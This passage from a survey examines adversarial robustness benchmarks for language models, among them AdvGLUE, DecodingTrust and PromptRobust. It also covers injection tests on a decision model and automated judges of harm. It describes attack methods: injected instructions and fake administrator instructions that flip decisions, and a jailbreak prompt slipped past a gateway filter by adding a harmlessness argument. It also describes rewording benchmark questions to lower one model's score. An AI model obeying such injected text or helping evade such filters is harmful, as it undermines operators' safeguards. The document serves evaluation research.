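A larger experiment supports the worry about selection. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four ordinary test sets against each of 18 models. For each model, they partly trained it on the task, took its internal vectors for each item, and fitted many simple classifiers to random subsets of the training data. They removed the test items that enough of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few more items dropped out.

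Filtering made the tests harder for almost every model, but it changed the rankings. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and nearly all fell between 35% and 45%, where a few items can change a model's rank. Models usually dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI. Most models scored at chance on its second and third rounds, but RoBERTa, the model ANLI's writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance.

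These tests used unaltered text, so they don't show how large the effect is in AdvGLUE. Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed. AdvGLUE's rule that four of five annotators must agree should reduce that problem for the items people checked, but it doesn't reduce the disadvantage for models related to the surrogates.

Bowman and Dahl object to this kind of selection on principle, arguing that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A developer could top the leaderboard with a model that makes as many errors as the old one but on different items, for instance by avoiding the old model's pretraining data. The test would miss the new errors because it contains only items that the old model got wrong. It could also leave out whole skills that the old model had mastered.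 They still see a use for occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, since each system then gets its own search.

### Edits aimed at one model

Someone can also produce this bias on purpose. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* reports an attempt to lower one model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, while sparing its competitors. The researchers used 285 questions and three open models of similar size. They attacked each model in turn with BAE, editing the question or the instruction but not the answer options, then gave the edited questions to all three:

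| Model attacked | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

Qwen2 leads on the original questions, but Llama leads on the questions edited to fool Qwen2. A reader could mistake all four rows for results from the same benchmark.

The researchers then added a constraint, accepting an edit only if the target answered wrongly and the other models answered correctly. When Mistral was the target, its accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose to 71%. When Qwen2 was the target, its accuracy fell to 47%, below Mistral's 51%. The paper's remaining results under this constraint mix the full set with a small chemistry subset, so they aren't comparable.

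BAE often changes a text's meaning, but the constraint gives some protection. If two other models still choose the original answer, the edited question probably still has that answer. The constraint also makes the edits weak evidence about the target's general robustness, because the search discarded every edit that changed either of the other models' answers.

The paper goes beyond its evidence in suggesting that larger models may be especially sensitive to some edits. In one test, accuracy fell from 69% to 52% for the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, but only from 59% to 51% for the 3-billion version. However, the attacks in these tests always targeted the larger model. When the researchers targeted the 3-billion version instead, its accuracy also fell by 17 points.

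A related method didn't need access to the target model's internals. The researchers trained a separate language model to rewrite the questions in ways that fooled only the target, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 71%. When they trained the rewriting model to help the target instead, the target's accuracy rose to 86%, but other models' scores fell by up to 21 points. A benchmark's wording can therefore favour or disadvantage a particular model.

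### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

AdvGLUE's developers had designed it for models fine-tuned on GLUE. When chatbots arrived, researchers began to put the same items into written prompts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested the version of 13 February 2023 on 576 items from AdvGLUE's public development set. ChatGPT beat nine other models on all five tasks:

| Task | Items | ChatGPT's errors | Accuracy |
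|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 59 | 60.1% |
| QQP | 78 | 14 | 82.1% |
| MNLI | 121 | 39 | 67.8% |
| QNLI | 148 | 51 | 65.5% |
| RTE | 81 | 20 | 75.3% |

The paper reports "attack success rates", such as 39.9% for SST-2. These must be plain error rates, because 59 errors in 148 items is 39.9%, and the paper lists random guessing at 50% on two-label tasks. It includes no results on the original texts, so the alterations may not have caused all 183 errors.

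Many of the models compared with ChatGPT may not have been doing the tasks. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical error rates on all five tasks and on ANLI. Flan-T5 matches both of them on QQP, QNLI and RTE. Models that gave every item the same label would produce this pattern. If so, ChatGPT's lead over them would show that it could follow the instructions, not that it could withstand altered text.

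*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT models, used the larger AdvGLUE test set and also measured accuracy on the matching unaltered items. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4 scored 78.4% on the altered items and 88.3% on the originals. GPT-3.5 scored 67.4% and 79.1%. The best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard scored 65.8% and 92.7%, so GPT-4 did much better on the altered items but worse on the originals.

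That is good evidence of progress on these items, but some of the 12.6-point gain may not come from greater robustness. GPT-4 was less similar to the surrogate models than any fine-tuned relative of BERT was. It was also better at hard questions. Its error rate was lower than GPT-3.5's by 8 points on word-level alterations, 11 points on sentence-level ones and 21 points on human-written items, many of which have no easier original version.

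The averages are also calculated differently. The 2021 score counts MNLI's two parts as one task and, for QQP, averages accuracy with a second measure, F1. *DecodingTrust* averages six accuracy figures, two of them from MNLI. Recalculating the 2021 results this way hardly changes DeBERTa's score but lowers ELECTRA's from 41.7 to 39.2.

### AdvGLUE++

To find attacks suited to newer models, *DecodingTrust* also ran five word-level attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on the open chatbots Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. A chatbot has no classification layer, so the attacks used the probability it gave to each possible answer after the prompt. *DecodingTrust* then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the altered texts, called AdvGLUE++.

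The table shows accuracy with the basic prompt. The last two columns cover only QQP, where the model decides whether two questions ask the same thing:

| Source of the items | GPT-4, all tasks | GPT-3.5, all tasks | GPT-4, QQP | GPT-3.5, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 67.4% | 92.2% | 82.0% |
| AdvGLUE++, from Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% | 23.1% | 24.6% |
| AdvGLUE++, from Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
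| AdvGLUE++, from StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% | 51.0% | 56.4% |

*DecodingTrust* concludes that both models are still vulnerable to strong attacks, but the QQP results suggest that wrong labels may explain part of the drop. Swapping one word can easily turn two equivalent questions into different ones, and the paper's description of how the team made AdvGLUE++ includes no human check. GPT-4 got 92% of AdvGLUE's altered pairs right but only 23% of those from Alpaca, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same. Two models that can do the task would score this low if the original answers to many of the pairs were no longer correct.

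The choice of surrogates may matter here too. Alpaca's developers trained it on data they gathered by prompting GPT-3.5, and Vicuna's developers used conversations that users had shared on the site ShareGPT. If such training passes on some of a model's weaknesses, these surrogates were closer to GPT-3.5 than BERT was. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 also shrank from 11 points on AdvGLUE to less than 4 on the items from StableVicuna. A fall from 78% on one benchmark to 56% on the other therefore does not reflect a change in the model, which was the same in both tests.

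### Altering the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered the instruction given to the model and left the review or maths problem unchanged. One bad instruction can spoil the answers to a whole dataset. They made 4,788 altered prompts with misspellings, word swaps and added sentences, as well as prompts written in six other languages and translated into English, mainly to imitate the mistakes and phrasing of ordinary users.

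They measured the relative fall in performance:

drop rate = 1 − (score with altered prompt / score with original prompt)

The drop rate is the share of the original score that is lost, so a fall from 90% to 72% and a fall from 50% to 40% both give 0.2. The average drop rate was 0.69 for Vicuna, 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for GPT-4. Word swaps lowered scores the most, with average drop rates of 0.31 for TextFooler and 0.33 for BERT-Attack, although the paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks. Including three worked examples in the prompt reduced the average drop rate from about 0.33 to 0.21.

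GPT-4's low figure isn't comparable with the others because Zhu and colleagues attacked each of the other models with prompts made to fool that model. Searching for such a prompt took about 100 passes through a dataset, which was too expensive with GPT-4, so they tested it only with the prompts they had made to fool ChatGPT.

Vicuna's drop rate of 0.83 on SST-2 probably arose because it stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read, rather than because it misunderstood the task. Even if it had scored 100% with the original prompt, that drop would leave it at 17%. A model that had lost track of the task should still score near 50% by guessing.

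### Scores since 2025

The most recent large AdvGLUE comparison in the research literature appears to be *aiXamine*, from April 2025. It covered more than 50 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0, and also used 38,054 items from AdvGLUE++. It reports that GPT-4o was susceptible to adversarial attacks and that OpenAI's models were weak on altered MNLI items. MNLI is also one of the hardest tasks in its original form. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 got 83% of the original MNLI items right, compared with 94% on RTE, so a low score on altered MNLI items should be read alongside the score on the original items.

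*aiXamine* wrongly describes AdvGLUE as a set of "jailbreak prompts". Jailbreak prompts are meant to make a model break its safety rules, whereas AdvGLUE tests models on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

*Generalizing Trust* (2025), which studies whether a strong model can learn trustworthy behaviour from a weaker one, scores its models on its own subset of AdvGLUE++. That is reasonable for comparing models within the paper, but the scores can't be compared directly with those from *aiXamine*.

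There seems to be no published AdvGLUE score for any leading model of 2026, and it is unclear whether the leading laboratories still run the test. Researchers have kept studying robustness with other tests, such as *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive a model is to changes in the prompt. The published AdvGLUE scores cover models from BERT to GPT-4o, and using them to estimate how current models would score would be guesswork.

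### How much chance can move a score

Most of these scores come with no margin of error. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 148 SST-2 items in the public development set. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 148), or about 7 points either way. The table gives the margin at 75% for each task in the public set and in the full test set:

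| Task | Public items | Margin | Test items | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 7.0 | 1,420 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 78 | 9.6 | 422 | 4.1 |
| MNLI, both parts | 283 | 5.0 | 1,864 | 2.0 |
| QNLI | 148 | 7.0 | 968 | 2.7 |
| RTE | 81 | 9.4 | 304 | 4.9 |

The true margins are wider, because many items share an original sentence and so aren't independent.

On SST-2, ChatGPT made 59 errors and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, made 66. Whether chance could explain this difference depends on how often the models disagreed. Chance is an unlikely explanation if they disagreed on only seven items and ChatGPT was right on all of them, but it could easily explain the difference if they disagreed on 47 items and ChatGPT was right on 27. The published totals are consistent with both cases. On QQP, ChatGPT made 14 errors on 78 items and text-davinci-003 made 43, a difference far too large to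 be explained by chance.

Bowman and Dahl estimate that a test needs a few thousand items to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. A small adversarial set therefore becomes much less useful for ranking models as they improve.

### Whether the model has seen the items

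A model may do well on an altered item because it saw that item, or the original, during training. Wang, Hu and colleagues worried that ChatGPT had been trained on language datasets published before 2022, so they chose newer datasets for another part of their study. AdvGLUE's public development set dates from 2021, so it raises the same concern.

The hidden test set offered only partial protection. Most of its items are altered versions of GLUE's public development items, so a model could have seen the original sentence and its label without seeing the alteration. The AdvGLUE team published the full test set with annotations in January 2024, and later models could have trained on the altered items too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes a related criticism of GLUE, arguing that models can memorise a finite test set that scores a single answer per item.

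Exposure doesn't always explain high scores, however. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on GLUE and ANLI items that they had damaged, for example by deleting every noun or shuffling the words. Earlier fine-tuned models had kept much of their accuracy on such items, which is a bad sign because a text without nouns often no longer supports the original answer. They looked for signs that the large models had seen the benchmarks, including exact matches in two models' public training data, and found no link between exposure and robustness. Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen.

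Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models keep their accuracy on damaged items because the datasets contain shortcuts, and that this kind of robustness reflects the benchmark more than the model. Only a model that reasoned before answering was an exception. Their result weakens the case for memorisation as a general explanation, but shuffling words is very different from AdvGLUE's alterations, so exposure to AdvGLUE could still affect scores on it.

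### Prompts and unreadable answers

A prompted model's score depends partly on the prompt. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 scored 82.0% on altered QQP pairs with the basic prompt and 56.2% with a longer description of the task. The gap was similar on unaltered pairs, so the longer prompt made the task harder whether or not the text had been altered. *DecodingTrust* still concludes that its three prompts made no significant difference, and GPT-3.5's average scores on altered items were close, at 63% to 67%.

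Prompts can matter even more when they include a defence. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as the price of a clock in a question about someone's age. Average accuracy across six datasets fell from 84.3% to 58.9% with the standard prompt. With other prompting methods it ranged from 52.0% to 74.0%. The highest figure came from the researchers' own method, which asks a language model to repair the question, then answers the repaired version. Because that score measures a two-step system, it should be listed separately from scores for a model alone.

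Evaluators must also decide how to score answers that aren't among the allowed labels. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled, and GPT-4 sometimes called a review "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative, which may be a sensible answer if the review is garbled.

The rule for scoring answers outside the listed options can reverse a comparison. When one prompt warned GPT-3.5 that an adversary might have altered the text, the model gave unlisted answers to 9.8% of the altered items, compared with 2.1% under the basic prompt. If these answers count as errors, accuracy is 64.1% with the warning and 67.4% without it. If they are left out, the figures are roughly 71% and 69%. Wang, Hu and colleagues processed some outputs by hand, which may give credit for sensible answers but makes the result harder to reproduce.

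### One attempt or many

Two evaluators can count the same failures and report very different success rates. One might report the share of attempts that succeed, and the other the share of items on which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attack that tries ten variants of each item succeeds at least once on 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of the items. A model that fails on 2% of attempts fails at least once on 18% of items after ten attempts per item, and on 87% after a hundred. An evaluator who compared that 87% with 10% for a model tested once per item would wrongly conclude that the first model was less robust.

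In practice, repeated attempts on the same item aren't independent. If a tenth of the items fail every time and the rest never do, the attack success rate is 10% by either count. Most results should lie somewhere between 10% and 65%, so converting one rate into the other requires the results for each item. Some of the failures would also occur if the evaluator resubmitted the original text unchanged.

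A search attack such as TextFooler often queries the model hundreds of times for one item, and a single successful alteration is enough to count that item as a failure for the model. In a fixed set such as AdvGLUE, the model is tested once on each altered text. TextFooler's 85% success rate against BERT on IMDB and GPT-4's 22% error rate on AdvGLUE would therefore measure different things even if the texts were the same.

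The term "attack success rate" hides these differences. In the AdvGLUE paper, it is the share of originally correct answers that an attack changed, while in the two 2023 studies of GPT models, it is the error rate on altered items. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the faulty formula printed in the AdvGLUE paper.

### What a comparable score must state

Another team should be able to repeat the test on a different model and know that only the model has changed. For that, a published score needs to state:

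- which items and which version of the benchmark the evaluator used, and when the items became public;
- which models the attacks targeted, which models' failures decided what stayed in the set, and how people checked the result;
- the exact model version, the full prompt, and any step that repairs or filters the input;
- accuracy on the matching unaltered items, under the same prompt;
- how the scoring program treats refusals and unlisted answers, and how many there were;
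- the number of attempts per item, the query limit, and whether one success is enough;
- how the evaluator averaged the tasks, with a margin of error that allows for items sharing an original.

To compare scores across years, researchers also need to rerun an older model under the new conditions. Otherwise, a change in the prompt or scoring program can look like progress.

To compare model families fairly, an evaluator could attack every model, test all of them on all the valid altered texts, and report scores separately according to which model the texts were made to fool. A model that beats its competitors only on texts made to fool them may simply make different mistakes. If it also scores higher on texts made to fool it than its competitors do on texts made to fool them, there is much stronger evidence that it is more robust.

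## Does resisting reworded text predict resisting real attackers?

Even a fair comparison on valid altered texts shows only which model copes better with rewording. A spam filter has to withstand spammers, who can do much more than swap synonyms. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect models to rank the same against rewording as against real attackers, and in one recent benchmark the two rankings were roughly opposite.

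### Attackers with more freedom

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences rarely took theirs from a real system. Most of those papers concerned images, but the complaint applies to text too. They grouped attackers by the inputs they can supply:

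- *Indistinguishable changes.* The attacker starts with a given input and can make only changes that nobody would notice.
- *Content-preserving changes.* The changes can be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers won't mind.
- *Non-suspicious inputs.* The attacker can supply anything that looks genuine to a person, such as a disguised face at a guarded entrance.
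- *Content-constrained inputs.* The attacker can supply anything that carries the necessary content. A spam email has to deliver its advertisement.
- *Unconstrained inputs.* Anything will do, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to indistinguishable changes, and found no convincing case. Subtlety often helps attackers, but if a subtle attempt fails, they can usually try an obvious one or start from a different input. TextFooler's rules fall somewhere between the first two groups, because it has to start with a given text and keep the new version similar, while a spammer can write a new message instead.

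An attacker may also have an easier way to cause the same error. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Attackers can also submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which the paper calls the test set attack. If a filter misses 5% of spam and its misses are independent, a spammer who sends 20 different messages has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A defence that handled synonyms better but missed 10% of ordinary spam would raise that chance to 88%.

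An experiment on handwritten digits shows how narrow a defence can be. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model with the best defence then known against small pixel changes. When they altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image also typically caused an error within six queries, without access to the model's internals.

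*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about text. Someone posting abuse wants to get past a filter and still be understood. Readers never see an original to compare the post with, so the changes don't need to be subtle. The poster usually learns only whether the post went through, and can't send hundreds of trial versions. In one example, the PWWS attack replaced words in an obscene sentence with obscure synonyms until it was no longer obscene or even comprehensible, which would defeat the poster's purpose.

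There is less direct evidence about what real attackers do. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that people spreading illicit online promotions used simple tricks instead of the elaborate methods in research papers. But the study compared these tricks with methods from computer vision, so it is only indirect evidence about text.

To imitate such attackers, Chen and colleagues wrote six simple rules for disguising words and adding irrelevant ones. They tested them on tasks that attackers might care about:

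| Task | TextFooler: success (queries) | BERT-Attack: success (queries) | Simple rules: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Unverified product reviews | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Spam emails | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Sensitive information in emails | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

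The simple rules beat TextFooler on every task and did about as well as BERT-Attack with far fewer queries. TextFooler may have done poorly partly because of the feedback it received. Its search relies on confidence scores, whereas Chen and colleagues recommend testing attackers who see only decisions.

On spam, no attack in the comparison succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. But every attack started from an existing email that the filter had caught, so the low rate doesn't show that the filter is safe from spammers, who can also write new emails.

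### When subtle changes still matter

Some attackers do have to satisfy human readers. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. In reply, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) give two more cases in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. A fake review has to get past a filter without looking machine-written to customers, and a phishing email has to convince people whose security training tells them to look for errors. A student disguising a copied essay has a similar problem.

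That is a good argument for testing natural-looking changes, but a weaker one for using TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues compare two altered versions of a film review that began "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A misspelling attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which could be a typing error. TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which looks much stranger. An attacker who needs fluent text today would probably ask a language model to rewrite the whole passage.

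The other reply is that the tests are useful even if nobody attacks a model this way. Chen and colleagues list security as one of four uses for adversarial texts, along with measuring robustness to varied input, explaining a model's decisions and supplying training data. Gilmer and colleagues likewise criticized only work that claimed to improve security. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, draws the same distinction. A classifier that changes its classification of a review when "film" becomes "films" has a fault, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. But we can learn little from that fault about how the classifier would fare against an attacker who uses other methods.

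### What changed Jev's decisions

*JevAdvBench* compares rewording with other kinds of attack on a single model, the decision model Jev. It applies twelve kinds of change to 862 questions across 71 scenarios, such as customer support and content moderation.

For each question and kind of change, a search tried different versions and used Jev's replies to improve them. The developers then sent the best version, unchanged, three more times. They counted a success only if Jev had answered the question correctly without the change and at least two of the three new answers were wrong.

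Three of the changes reword the text. Others add irrelevant background, someone's opinion about the answer, or a flawed argument for a wrong answer. Others are prompt injections, meaning text that gives the model instructions its operator did not intend. The table shows nine of the twelve:

| Change | Correct decisions flipped | Median queries per success | Wrong with confidence of at least 0.8 |
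|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 24.1% | 578 | 7.3% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 109 | 0.7% |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 8.0% | 18 | 0.4% |
| Reordered options | 2.4% | 24 | 0% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 | 23% |
| Someone's opinion | 57.5% | 24 | 15% |
| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 24 | 27% |
| Injected instruction | 92.0% | 24 | 41% |
| Instruction posing as an administrator's | 86.1% | 24 | 31% |

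Flawed arguments flipped more than eight times as many decisions as synonyms did, although the synonym search was allowed more queries (256 against 96). In one example, a customer asks how many virtual payment cards they can create per day, and Jev has to choose what a complete answer must contain. The correct option is a limit. Rewording the question left Jev's answer unchanged, with a confidence of 1.00. When the developers added a flawed argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev chose the balance with a confidence of about 0.96.

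The last column of the table shows the share of attacked requests that were answered wrongly with confidence above the threshold, for multiple-choice and scoring questions only. This matters to companies that let software act on confident answers and send the rest to a person. When synonyms flipped a decision, Jev's confidence usually fell below the threshold, so a person would have checked the answer. Flawed arguments, however, often left Jev both wrong and confident.

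The developers also tested Jev as a filter in Agentgateway, software that screens requests before they reach a chatbot. The filter rejected a well-known prompt for getting around a chatbot's rules all three times. When the developers added an argument that the request was harmless, the filter let the prompt through all three times. They had picked this version of the prompt after trying others on a copy of the filter, and they used a dummy server in place of the chatbot. So the test shows that the filter can fail, but not how often it would fail or whether a chatbot would have obeyed the prompt.

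### How far to trust these figures

Random variation in Jev's answers can't explain the results. When the developers sent unaltered questions again, 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong. An attack counted as a success only if two of three final answers were wrong, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tests if errors were independent. Those three queries came after the search, so one chance error during the search could not count as a success.

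On a sample of 465 pairs of a question and a kind of change, the first version tried flipped 13.1% of decisions, while the full search flipped 43.2%. An evaluator who tried only one version per question would therefore have missed most of the weaknesses. For rewording and misspelling, the first version flipped only 0.8% of decisions, which suggests that Jev handles ordinary variation in how people phrase questions well.

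The reference answers are less independent than is ideal, because 586 of the 862 are answers that Jev itself gave consistently over ten runs. People reviewed or decided another 185, agreement among three language models determined 41, and a program computed the remaining 50.

Three language models audited the reference answers by answering all the questions without seeing them. They agreed with 584 of the 591 reference answers that had come from Jev, and the developers reviewed the other seven and corrected five. The audit makes widespread errors unlikely, but language models can share a mistake. If the three models shared one of Jev's, the reference answer would still be wrong, and an edit that moved Jev to the right answer would count as a successful attack.

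Using Jev's own answers also inflates its clean accuracy of 92.9%. If Jev gave the same answers again on those 586 questions, it got only about 78% of the other 276 right. This affects the flip rates less, because they cover only questions where Jev's first answer matched the reference.

Language models also checked whether each change preserved the correct answer. Before this check, synonyms had a success rate of 27.5%, three times the final figure. The check still let through some poor edits, including an ungrammatical version of the card question that began "In what manner many disposable virtual cards". When a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled 52 altered questions, the first stage of the check agreed with its labels only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.14). A later, stricter stage agreed more closely (kappa 0.41).

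These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between synonyms and arguments. Even if every flawed argument that failed the check counted as an unsuccessful attack, arguments would still flip roughly half of Jev's decisions, compared with about 6% for synonyms on the same basis.

### Comparing the two kinds of resistance across models

The results for Jev show that one model can resist rewording and still be easy to attack in other ways. A rewording score could nevertheless be useful if models that did better on it also tended to resist other attacks. *JevAdvBench* includes eight open decision models that received the texts made to fool Jev, without any further search. The table lists them from most to least resistant to rewording, including misspellings:

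| Model | Rewording | Background, opinions and arguments | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider-4B | 6.1% | 86.4% | 84.2% |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 6.2% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Von 1.3 | 6.9% | 74.6% | 63.3% |
| Open-Jev-9B | 8.9% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 9.1% | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Kev-4B | 9.8% | 73.4% | 59.3% |
| CLM v0.1 | 11.4% | 54.4% | 48.9% |
| jevhome-E | 12.2% | 57.5% | 44.0% |

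The model that best resisted rewording was the easiest to mislead with injected instructions, and the one that resisted it least was the hardest to mislead. The rank correlation between those two columns is −0.79, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The rank correlation between rewording and the middle column is −0.55.

Unlike the rest, the bottom two models compare a vector for the input with a vector for each option and don't follow instructions, which protects them from injected instructions. Across the other six models, the correlation with injection is −0.49, which could easily be chance with so few models. The rewording figures may also be low partly because the edits transfer poorly to other models, since they came from a search targeting Jev.

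So these results are evidence against using a rewording score as a substitute for an injection test, though they don't establish that resisting rewording makes a model easier to attack. *DecisionRobust* also provides evidence against this substitution. Rewording had its lowest success rate, 11.4%, on a model that failed 55.3% of the time under injection.

This may be because the two tests measure different abilities. To handle a paraphrase, a model has to respond to what the text means. An injected instruction also has meaning, but the model has to evaluate it without obeying it. Better language understanding helps with paraphrases but may not help with injected instructions.

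### Training on one attack to resist another

Training a model on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, could also protect it from realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* on three tasks: classifying text, detecting hijacked computers from their network traffic, and detecting malicious Windows programs.

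For text, they treated the misspelling attack DeepWordBug as unrealistic and TextFooler and PWWS as realistic, because automatic proofreading eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Chen and colleagues would nearly reverse these labels, since they think real attackers are more likely to misspell words than to search for synonyms. The experiment is better read as a test of whether training on misspellings helps against word swaps.

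The table gives the accuracy under attack of DistilBERT after different training:

| Texts | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
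| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped a little on every dataset and against every attack, giving between 12% and 56% of the improvement from training on TextFooler's texts. It never matched that improvement, even with up to 20 rounds of training instead of 5.

Training on TextFooler's texts protected the model against PWWS about as well as against TextFooler, so robustness carries over between these two kinds of word swap. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to ignore changes that matter, since both attacks often alter a text's meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't report whether training on synonyms helps against misspellings. That result would be more useful to someone running a content filter.

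The other two domains gave opposite results. For network traffic, training on an unrealistic attack raised accuracy under the realistic one from as low as 0% to 100% on all three datasets. For malicious programs, training on unrealistic attacks left accuracy at about 76%, while training on the realistic attack raised it to 95%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to how similar the attacks are. On network traffic, both attacks made their largest change to the same measurement, the number of bytes sent from one port. On malicious programs, they changed different features and moved the inputs in different directions. But direction can't be the whole explanation, because the two text attacks moved inputs in about as similar a direction as the two traffic attacks did, yet the protection on text was only partial. Anyone hoping that a defence will carry over has to test it against the attack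 in question.

Whether such training is worthwhile also depends on how often attackers appear. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, suggested weighing accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack. Suppose a defence costs L points of clean accuracy and gains G points under attack. If every error matters equally, the defence pays off when attackers send more than this share of the inputs:

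L / (L + G)

On film reviews, training on TextFooler's texts lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 3.2 points and raised it under TextFooler by 12.2. The training would therefore improve overall accuracy only if attackers using TextFooler sent at least 21% of all reviews. The equivalent figure is about 8% for tweets, and it was 7.1% in an image example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce. A defence against an attack that hardly anyone uses would rarely improve overall accuracy unless it caused almost no loss on unaltered inputs.

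### Misinformation detectors

Misinformation detectors have real opponents, who need readers to understand and believe the altered claim. In the 2024 competition, texts altered mainly by word swaps usually didn't meet that need, because their meaning had changed. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, which introduces the benchmark BODEGA, adds that the usual measures of success ignore how many queries an attack needs. Someone spreading false stories who has to submit a thousand versions may well give up or lose the account before one gets through.

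Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker much more tightly in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. Their attacker had ten queries per claim and saw only whether the detector judged the claim true or false. The detectors looked up evidence before deciding. Language models rewrote each claim as a whole, and automatic checks tested whether the rewrite kept the original meaning.

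Against three modern detectors, the rewrites succeeded between 20% and 40% of the time. Word-level and character-level attacks, including TextFooler, succeeded at most 3.9% of the time, but they were tested less directly. They need confidence scores that the detectors didn't give, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against surrogate models and then tried the altered texts on the detectors. The result still shows that a detector can look almost immune to a standard attack and fail on a fifth or more of rewritten claims. The rewrites' true success rate may be lower, since automatic checks of meaning often pass texts that people would reject.

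The design of the detector mattered even more. An older system that matched words in a fixed collection of evidence failed on 97% of rewritten claims. Testing the classifier alone would miss failures in the evidence search, because even a perfect classifier can receive the wrong evidence.

### When another model has to judge the answer

Evaluators can score a decision model by checking whether its answers match the reference. But attacks on chatbots often aim to produce harmful text, so evaluators have to judge whether the reply is harmful. They usually leave this to another language model, and its mistakes raise or lower the attack's reported success rate.

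*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared these automatic judges with people. It used five attack methods on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. One widely used judge was right only 45% of the time on replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unaltered harmful requests.

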